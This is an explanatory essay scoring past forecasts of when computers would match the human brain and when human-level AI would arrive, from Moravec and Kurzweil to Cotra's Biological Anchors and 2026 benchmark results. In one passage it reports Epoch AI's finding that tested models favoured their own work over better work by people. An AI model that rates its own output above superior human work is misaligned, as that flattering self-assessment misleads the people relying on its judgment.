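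The spending forecast looks good, since AI chips and data centers alone already cost nearly $1 trillion a year. The price forecast looks too early, because if chips keep improving by 30% a year, $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second until the mid-2040s. AI Impacts also asks why the threshold should be a billion times human brainpower, when matching human brainpower in the early 2030s would already be a huge change.

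The book also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that judges would take it for a person. Kurzweil knew that this needed more than fast hardware, which his essay calls a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and knowledge of the brain to grow exponentially, but he never showed that this knowledge would come as quickly as the hardware.

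### Measuring how fast the brain communicates

*A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, AI Impacts, 2015) compared brains with computers without counting the brain's calculations. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of communication, because large computers spend much of their time moving data between processors and the brain uses a lot of its energy sending signals. The TEPS test measures how many links a computer follows each second as it searches a huge random network. In a brain, the nearest equivalent to following a link is a signal crossing a synapse.

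AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer of the time managed 23 trillion. At 26 cents an hour per billion TEPS, renting a brain's worth cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years. It would then reach $100 an hour, a good professional's pay, after

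4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years or 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years,

so between about 2022 and 2028. Grace rounded this to seven to 14 years.

The forecast has held up on speed but not on price. According to NVIDIA, a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips set a record of 410 trillion TEPS in late 2025, which is well within the range for a brain. At $3 an hour per chip, that cluster costs about $25,000 an hour, or 6 cents an hour per billion TEPS. The price per TEPS had fallen about fourfold in ten years, whereas AI Impacts' rate implied a fall of more than 300-fold. Matching a brain's TEPS would still cost between $1,100 and $38,000 an hour. NVIDIA was aiming for a record rather than a low price, so a cheaper setup may exist, but it would have to be 11 times cheaper to meet even the easiest version of the forecast.

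### A hundred trillion parameters by 2022

In 2017 a commenter on an internet forum pointed out that Google's largest neural networks had grown from 1 billion parameters in 2012 to 130 billion in 2016. The commenter called this a hundredfold increase in five years and predicted a network of 100 trillion parameters, the popular figure for the brain, in about 2022. But at that rate, the 770-fold growth from 130 billion to 100 trillion would take a little over seven years, longer than the commenter allowed.

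The real obstacle was in the same comment: the difficulty of training grows with the square of the parameter count. A network 770 times as large would need about 590,000 times the computation. The commenter hoped that a new training method from OpenAI would get around this, but it never replaced the standard one. Oddly, the prediction about ability did better than the one about size. The commenter expected the AI of 2022 to understand most human language, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, with a model probably hundreds of times smaller than 100 trillion parameters. (The commenter also expected it to do most things people can do, which it couldn't.)

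In August 2021 Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, announced the "world's first brain-scale AI solution". Its CS-2 computer, the size of a small refrigerator, could support models of 120 trillion parameters. The main change was a separate memory unit of up to 2.4 petabytes, which holds the parameters and streams them to the chip one layer at a time. For a model of that size, this is 20 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit number takes only two bytes, but training also requires storing data on how each parameter is changing.

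Cerebras had announced capacity for a 120-trillion-parameter model but had not trained one. *Cerebras prepares for the era of 120 trillion parameter neural networks* describes the network in question as synthetic. Ten months later, Hestness, Vecharynski and colleagues (2022) reported in *Cerebras Sets Record for Largest AI Models Ever Trained on Single Device* that the company's record for one CS-2 was 20 billion parameters, one six-thousandth of the advertised capacity.

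The rumour about GPT-4 also came from Cerebras, whose head, Andrew Feldman, told Wired in August 2021 that he understood from talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. By early 2023, a diagram showing GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous GPT-4 had spread across social media, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly dismissed it. GPT-4 came out that March with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, less than 2% of the rumoured number. Leading models then became smaller.

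### BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters

A Chinese research project called BaGuaLu went further than Cerebras. In April 2022 its researchers reported that they could train a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, using the 37 million processor cores of a new Sunway supercomputer. They said they could also train a model with 174 trillion parameters, and compared that count to the number of synapses in the brain.

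"Capability" here means that the machine can hold such a model and run the training procedure on it, but a useful model also needs enough training. Training the sparse 150-trillion-parameter model described earlier would take 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 570 years at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. In three months, the whole supercomputer could do less than half of GPT-4's training. BaGuaLu was an advance in supercomputer software, but it did not produce a useful model with 174 trillion parameters. The title of its successor, *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), mentions efficient training on 10,000 chips but not the brain.

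In 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a model with 10 trillion parameters, which matched the low estimate of the brain equivalent, though hardly anyone noticed. They used 512 chips for ten days. Even at full rated speed, those chips could have done less than half the computation used to train GPT-3. The model predicted text better than its predecessor.

### Markram's simulated brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, said at a conference in Oxford in July 2009 that his team could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project was already simulating small pieces of rat cortex on a supercomputer. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger Human Brain Project for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

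In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the Human Brain Project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it in 2015. That year his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The 2019 deadline passed, and the project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

Even with more computing power, researchers would still have had to decide what counts as success. Dettmers complained in 2015 that they could check only whether a simulation's electrical activity resembled a brain's, not what that activity meant or did. He would have taken a simulated visual system seriously if it could recognize handwritten digits or the objects in photographs. A simulation of 86 billion neurons that couldn't do this would have met Markram's deadline, but we would have learned very little from it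 about when AI will match people.

### Forecasts of a long wait

Dettmers argued that a singularity was unlikely this century because Kurzweil had badly underestimated the brain's computing power. Recent experiments had shown that a neuron's branches process signals themselves and that neurons can learn without firing. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a whole image-recognition network and estimated that the brain performs roughly 10²¹ FLOP per second, which he treated as a lower bound. That is 50,000 times Kurzweil's figure and more than 400 times LineShine's speed.

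Some of the inputs were poor. Dettmers assumed that the average neuron in the cerebellum has 25,000 synapses and concluded that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation. His average implies about 1,600 trillion synapses in the cerebellum, over 200 times the estimate from counting its main cell types separately. He also claimed that neuroscience knowledge doubles about every year, so Kurzweil, writing in 2005, had used less than 1% of what people knew by 2015. But estimates of the brain's synapse count, for example, had not changed a hundredfold in that time.

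Nobody can check Dettmers's forecast until 2100. But his argument already looks weak, because AI needs much less computation for many skilled tasks than he thought. When Kimi K3 writes 50 tokens a second, it does about 10¹³ FLOP per second, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for a brain.

Experts have disagreed just as widely. For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked ten people when computers would be as capable as the brain. Kurzweil said 2029. The economist Robin Hanson said within about a century if researchers learn to copy brains into computers, and two to four centuries if they don't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks changed the question to machines as intelligent "and as conscious" as humans, and said those were well over 100 years away. He said even a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog might take 50 to 100 years.

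These answers can't all be right, but most of them will be very hard to prove wrong. Checking Brooks's would require a test for consciousness, which nobody has. The psychologist Gary Marcus gave the most useful answer, predicting that machines would take 20 to 50 years to read, comprehend and reason about novel situations as fluently as people. The earliest date in that range is 2037. Language models already read unfamiliar documents and answer hard questions about them, so his range will probably prove too late, at least for reading.

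### Sorting the errors

| Forecast | Deadline | Result | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s: human equivalence | 1980s | Missed | Assumed funding that never came |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million, then $1,000 | 2010, 2030 | Both early | None on speed |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in a home computer | 2030 | Reached about 2025 | Memory fell far behind |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 | 2019 | About 50 times short | Growth slowed |
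| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ in a supercomputer | 2010 | Reached 2013 | Slightly early |
| Markram, 2009: simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed | Promise tied to funding |
| Grace, 2015: brain-level TEPS for $100 an hour | 2022 to 2029 | At least 11 times too expensive in 2025 | Growth slowed |
| Dettmers, 2015: no singularity | 2100 | Open | Probably too high a brain estimate |
| Forum commenter, 2017: 100 trillion parameters | 2022 | Missed | Growth slowed |
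| Feldman, 2021: GPT-4 with 100 trillion parameters | GPT-4's release | 1.8 trillion reported | Sales talk and hearsay |

As with parameter counts, an error in the brain estimate matters more when growth is slow. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed is 200 times Moravec's. If computing per dollar doubles every year, that difference delays the date by less than eight years, which is why Kurzweil could say that even large errors in his estimate hardly mattered. If computing per dollar grows 30% a year, the delay is 20 years. Moravec's forecast therefore succeeded partly because his target was low. If matching the brain really takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, home computers will reach that speed in about 2034 by the same measure, a few years after his deadline.

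Mistaking a machine's capacity for a trained model is easier to avoid. Cerebras and BaGuaLu both described how large a model their machines could hold, and a reader only had to ask how much text the model had trained on and what it could do.

Well-known forecasters confuse hardware with ability less often than their critics suggest. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected ability to come years after hardware, and Grace described only what would follow if hardware were enough. Bostrom (1998) also treated software as a separate problem in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, a forecast that is still open. The popular argument assumes no such delay. But in 2024, renting 20 Nvidia H200s, which together match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, cost about $60 an hour, and AI did not suddenly become as capable as a person when the price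 fell that low.

Markram needed funding for a project that only made sense if a brain-scale machine was within reach, and Cerebras was selling memory for models that nobody had yet trained. Most people who saw the GPT-4 diagram had no way of knowing that its number came from someone selling hardware. Having something to sell doesn't make a forecast wrong, though, and AI Impacts got prices wrong with nothing to gain.

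## Does matching the brain's computation predict human-level ability?

A machine with the brain's speed can do very little until someone trains it, which is one reason AI did not become human-level when such machines became cheap to rent. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training instead of speed. Her draft report, Biological Anchors, used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her central estimate was about 2050.

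Most of her economic assumptions have held up, but algorithms improved much faster than she expected. Her critics also doubted that facts about the brain help predict the date at all.

### Six estimates of the training requirement

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. After comparing natural and engineered systems, she assumed that an AI would be less efficient than a brain and so need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 guide by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how she used this figure to derive six estimates of total training computation.

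The lifetime anchor estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI from the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds does 10²⁴ FLOP in total, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this was far too low, because it implied that AI projects of the time should already have had a good chance of producing transformative AI. She raised the estimate to a median of 10²⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report.

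The evolution anchor is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra estimated it at 10⁴¹ FLOP by multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. The per-animal figure is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because other animals add little to the total.

Three more anchors describe a neural network that does as much computation as Cotra thought a human-level AI would need. At about 10 FLOP per parameter for each second of experience, such a network has 10¹⁵ parameters, five times the middle estimate of the brain equivalent. Scaling laws from earlier models implied that it would need roughly 10¹⁴ training examples. If each example contains H seconds of experience, training takes

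10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × H = H × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra called H the effective horizon length, meaning the amount of experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to the model helped. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of learning to write essays. H is short if the model can learn by practising the next sentence over and over, but much longer if it has to finish a whole essay before getting useful feedback. The compute needed for training grows in proportion to H. Cotra considered three ranges for H: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

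The genome anchor assumes that a transformative model needs as much processing power as the brain but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It also assumes a long horizon, because evolution gets feedback on a genome only after an animal has lived with it.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
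| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are from Alexander's guide. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Both sets of weights add up to 90%, and Cotra assigned the other 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

### From a requirement to a date

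In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to bring this within reach:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.
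- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

These trends correspond to annual growth factors of about 1.32, 1.41 and 1.3, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.4 each year after 2025. For each year, Cotra estimated the chance that the largest affordable training run would meet the requirement. This gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

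### How the inputs fared

Alexander returned to the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He relied on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's measurements. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, though they wrote before most of the data center boom. They made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs.

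Cotra and Davidson were furthest off on algorithms. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI puts the gain at 200%, a factor of 3.0. Computation itself grew 3.6× a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7× a year. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, by Hernandez and Brown. They found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a 2012 model, to reach the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7× a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad, unsolved problem than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that the opposite was true, because researchers had already found most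 of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any of her other main inputs.

For example, the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹¹ from 2020. If it grows by a factor of g each year, that takes 11 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

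| Assumption | Growth per year | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.4× | 28.9 | 2049 |
| Expected rate in Alexander's review | 3.6× | 19.8 | 2040 |
| The same, with only algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 12.0 | 2032 |
| Measured rate | 10.7× | 10.7 | 2031 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by eight years, and correcting everything else as well brings it forward by just one more. Part of the error comes from Cotra's decision to slow that rate. If she had kept Hernandez and Brown's 1.7×, the date in the second row would have been about three years earlier.

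The example leaves out the limits in Cotra's model. For this anchor, she allowed algorithms to improve by a factor of 1,000 in total. At 3.0× a year, they would reach that limit in a little over six years, by late 2026. After that, only hardware and spending would grow, and the date in the last row would be 2034. Spending can't keep multiplying through the 2030s either, so assuming a constant growth rate is less reliable for later dates.

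Cotra's error on algorithms is documented, but her date could still be right. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible mainly because most forecasters now expect human-level AI sooner, so he is judging her forecast against other forecasts. If transformative AI arrives before 2030, the 8% probability Cotra gave it will have a Brier score of 0.85, where the worst possible score is 1.

### Davidson's model and the date 2030

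According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's 2023 model used Cotra's method to set the training requirement and added the effect of AI on its own development. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that impressive demonstrations could attract investors, who would pay for larger training runs, and that AI could do some of the research itself. By his account, these effects moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

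Crox made two changes to Davidson's model to get the 2030 date that Alexander attributes to Epoch AI's numbers. New growth rates moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked out from this how much more effective compute full automation would take, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. With both changes, the central case was late 2028, and the average over faster and slower cases was 2030.

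So about half of the shift came from a judgment about how useful AI already was. Crox said this 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence, and tried values from 1% to 10%. The new requirement is also extrapolated from existing AI systems and no longer depends on the brain, so the 2030 date is weak support for the idea that matching the brain's computation predicts ability.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that forecasters take the computation comparison seriously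 only because they know less about that difference.

On his account, the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Moravec could predict the available computing power correctly and still have no idea when human-level AI would arrive.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress against the past. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, AI methods improved only about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. A researcher with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power could then have reproduced anything AI did in 2021, which Yudkowsky found absurd. Cotra's rate turned out to be too low. At 3.0× a year, the improvement over those 15 years would have been about 14 million-fold.

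The comparison with watts is less convincing. Scaling laws relate a model's training computation to how well it predicts text, and no similar law relates its power supply to anything it can do. Training computation is therefore evidence about a model's ability. But scaling laws describe AI models and don't show where on the curve a brain would be. Cotra had to estimate that using anchors, whose medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

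Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He read the report as setting a soft upper limit on the date. If training a huge model by brute force would work, then by the time someone can afford it, someone will probably have done it or found a cheaper way. On this reading, new methods can only make the date earlier, and Cotra doesn't need to know what they will be.

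This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new methods. But it depends on brute force working at all, which Yudkowsky doubted, and it doesn't explain why an upper limit should serve as a central estimate. Cotra used it that way because she expected other obstacles, such as a shortage of data or slow testing, to delay the date by roughly as much as new methods brought it forward, though she had no measurements to support this.

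Yudkowsky's technical expectations have a mixed record. He thought that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would probably level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Nobody has tested exactly this, because nobody has trained a model that large and developers have since changed the design and training. But models descended from that design are now far better than GPT-4. He also gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of what could make Cotra's method obsolete, though he doubted they would lead anywhere. The largest open models all work that way now, which supports his general point that researchers find methods that need less compute.

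### Nostalgebraist's objection

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that a model with many parts can depend almost entirely on one or two guesses, and mainly criticized Cotra's assumption about how far computing prices would fall. Her spreadsheet gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if hardware never improved again, 52% if prices fell about 900-fold, and 78% with the full improvement she assumed.

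Defenders of the report replied that this change was modest given such an enormous range of prices, and that it hardly affected the chances over the next 10 or 20 years. They were probably right about hardware prices. But Nostalgebraist had also mentioned in passing that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and Alexander concludes that this point mattered more than the main argument.

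Alexander's 2022 experiment shows how easy it was to miss this. He made algorithms improve faster in Cotra's spreadsheet, but also slowed economic growth, spending and the fall in computing prices. He changed the weights of the anchors too. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, so the model looked robust, but changing several inputs at once had hidden the effect of algorithms. Changing them one at a time, over the range a well-informed person might believe, would have been a better test.

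Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, traced the problem to Cotra's use of single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved, even though she gave a wide range for the training requirement. This made her final range too narrow, and it left less than a 10% chance for dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

Judgment also affected the dates people drew from the model. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky gave his own median as 40 years away, and said he knew several people who had used the same report to get 15 years or less. He openly preferred to err towards later dates, because he thought a surprising claim needed more evidence. One reader of Alexander's review suspected social pressure towards late dates at Open Philanthropy, but admitted that this would be very hard to disprove. Whatever the motive, the effect of rounding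 towards later dates at every step compounds. Five adjustments that each slow progress by 10% a year together slow it by about 40%.

### The 2026 rejoinder

Alexander was fairly kind to Cotra. He argued that progress had come from more computation and better algorithms, as she said it would, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. He said Yudkowsky was right that the dates would be earlier than Cotra thought. He also defended the anchors, since removing the highest and lowest barely changes the result.

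A rejoinder published soon after the review objected that this defence gives too much credit to luck. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5% growth, but assigns some probability to the second coming of Christ and some to a visit by generous aliens. Even if the two extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would stop trusting the economist. On this view, an anchor based on the total computation of nematodes should have made readers doubt the process that produced the other five.

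The rejoinder also explains when multiplying rough guesses works. If five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. That is accurate enough for estimating the number of car dealerships in a country. The method fails when one input is a guess about something nobody understands, because careful estimates of the other inputs can't make up for that guess.

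The dispute over paradigms depends on whether models that reason at length before answering count as a new paradigm. According to the rejoinder, they are just the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before, yet models kept improving. Alexander thought the change was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Other commenters added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

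OpenAI's figures for text prediction support both sides. The long flat stretch before 2026 means that models were gaining from something Cotra's model did not include, but the sharp improvement since then fits her emphasis on larger and more efficient training. The best argument for Cotra is that she tracked the right quantities. Her critics have the stronger argument on the training requirement, because nothing since 2020 has shown that any of her anchors was correct.

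### Human-level computation without human-level ability

The unadjusted lifetime anchor is the most direct version of the claim that matching the brain's computation brings human-level ability, and we can already check it against existing models. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than a brain performs in 30 years on Carlsmith's central estimate, yet PaLM was clearly not as capable as an adult. At the top of Carlsmith's main range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a brain's 30-year total is 10²⁶ FLOP, which Grok 4's training compute passed in 2025.

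Cotra's higher anchors are harder to test. If effective compute has grown 10.7× a year since GPT-3, it passed her adjusted lifetime median of 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2024. That counts only slightly against her forecast, since she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%. At the same rate, effective compute will pass the short-horizon median of 10³² in late 2028.

It seems premature to rule out the short horizon, as Alexander does on the grounds that AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and is still not transformative. He relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI can complete. But METR measures what a model can do after training, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs for useful feedback during training. A model trained on short pieces of text may learn to finish long jobs, as in Karnofsky's essay example. Also, by the calculation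 above, nobody has yet used as much effective compute as the short-horizon anchor requires.

Model size has also predicted ability poorly. Cotra assumed 10¹⁵ parameters for her neural network anchors, about 360 times as many as Kimi K3 has. In 2021 Karnofsky thought that models approaching the size of a human brain might match what people can do with about one second of thought. In 2026 AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, though the models behind them are probably only a few percent of the brain's size.

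Some of the results are far beyond what most experts can do. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams's *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used to derive many other results. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened. The companies have not published the sizes of these models, but a model with 200 trillion parameters would be many times larger than any known model.

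Results on ordinary office work were very different. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

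The test covers only one employer's tasks, and its staff may set a high standard. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI becomes human-level all at once when it reaches some size. A proof is either valid or not, so a model can try thousands of approaches and a computer can check each one. Nobody can check a research report that way, and a model gains little from writing more drafts if it can't tell which are good. If this is the main reason for the difference, better feedback during training might help more than extra parameters. It is also possible that judgment needs a much larger model, and nobody can rule that out until someone trains one.

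### Other yardsticks

If parameter counts and training computation predict ability poorly, people who want to track AI need something else to measure. One candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives the next two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity directly measures the combined effect of size, data and algorithms, which effective compute only estimates.

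On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

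Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

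OpenAI's data support Kaplan's first point. Anyone tracking only perplexity from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would have concluded that almost nothing had happened in nearly three years. Perplexity also depends on the text, so OpenAI's results on its own code aren't directly comparable with another company's results on different text. And perplexity has no obvious human level, so someone would still have to decide which value counts as exceeding people.

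The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so it includes gains from every stage of training. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. The scale depends on statistical choices, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's method on 4 November, days before Fable's record.

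The index is probably the best of these measures for comparing models, but it can miss large differences in practical work. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index, yet scored 17 percentage points lower when Epoch AI graded both models' work by hand. The most relevant evidence for when AI passes human ability is hand grading against people who do the same job, but this is slow, expensive and limited to the jobs chosen for testing.

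## How often have confident AI timeline claims been right?

Every prediction that human-level AI would exist by a date now past has been wrong. This was unavoidable, because human-level AI still doesn't exist. Predictions with later dates can't be scored yet, so the success rate will stay at zero until human-level AI arrives, whether that takes one year or 500.

Most of the predictions were about AI that can do nearly everything people can. Recent models' failures on Epoch AI's own research tasks showed that such AI has not arrived, though some people would say that human-level AI is already here by a different definition.

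### Ten invented predictions

Suppose ten people each predict that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date, and it arrives in 2032. Their dates are 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020, 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2100. By December 2026, five of the predictions have expired, all of them wrong. By the day before AI arrives, a sixth has also failed, so the success rate is still zero. When AI arrives, the other four prove right and the success rate rises to 40%, without any improvement in the forecasters' judgment.

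The new score also depends on how we read the predictions. Someone who says "by 2100" may mean "around 2100". If a prediction counts as right only when AI arrives within five years of the date, the people who said 2030 and 2035 are right, but those who said 2045, 2060 and 2100 are now wrong because AI came much earlier than they predicted.

| Predicted date | Score in December 2026 | Score after arrival in 2032, counting "by" | Score after arrival in 2032, counting "within five years" |
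|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010, 2020 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2030 | Open | Wrong | Right |
| 2035 | Open | Right | Right |
| 2045, 2060, 2100 | Open | Right | Wrong |
| Success rate | 0 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If AI arrived in 2062 instead, only one of the ten would be right on either reading. Today's score would be 0 out of 5 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

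If ten sceptics had said that AI would *not* arrive before those same dates, five would have been right by now and none wrong. Comparing the records of optimists and sceptics before AI arrives therefore always favours the sceptics.

We can partly check the accuracy of predictions before their dates arrive by comparing them with each other. If one person predicts 2030 and another 2080, at least one of them will be wrong by 25 years or more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) applies this reasoning to published predictions, which differ by a century or so, so many must be off by decades. The predictions could still be informative as a group, since early and late errors may partly cancel.

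### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in AI predictions that can be seen before anyone knows whether the predictions are right. They used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the 50% date if there was one, or the median answer from a group of experts.

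The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which was the answer in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala detected no benefit from expertise and concluded that people should be much less certain about any AI timeline.

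Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect this. Research on expertise finds that people judge well when they repeat the same kind of task and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished steady work, which managers can schedule fairly well, from new insights, which hardly anyone can schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859. They thought its age was some evidence that a solution probably wasn't close. A proof came with the help of AI in November 2026, 14 years after their paper.

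The cluster around 20 years looks suspicious because the predicted wait should shrink as time passes if forecasts are good. If AI was 20 years away in 1990, it should have been ten years away in 2000. But most people in the database made their predictions within 20 years of one another, which left little time for the wait to shrink. Armstrong's use of midpoints may also have added to the cluster. If he read "within 40 years" as a range, he would have recorded it as a prediction of 20 years.

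The cluster also doesn't show that the next prediction of 20 years will fail. Someone who predicts every year that AI will arrive within 20 years will be wrong for a long time, but every prediction they make in the last 20 years before it arrives will be right. The 15 failed predictions are also weak evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1965 prediction that AI would take 60 years couldn't have been among them.

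The pattern still comes up in discussions of newer forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, 2047, again falls about two decades ahead. However, the same survey a year earlier had given 2060, which was then 38 years away, so the researchers weren't just repeating the usual number.

### The misread column

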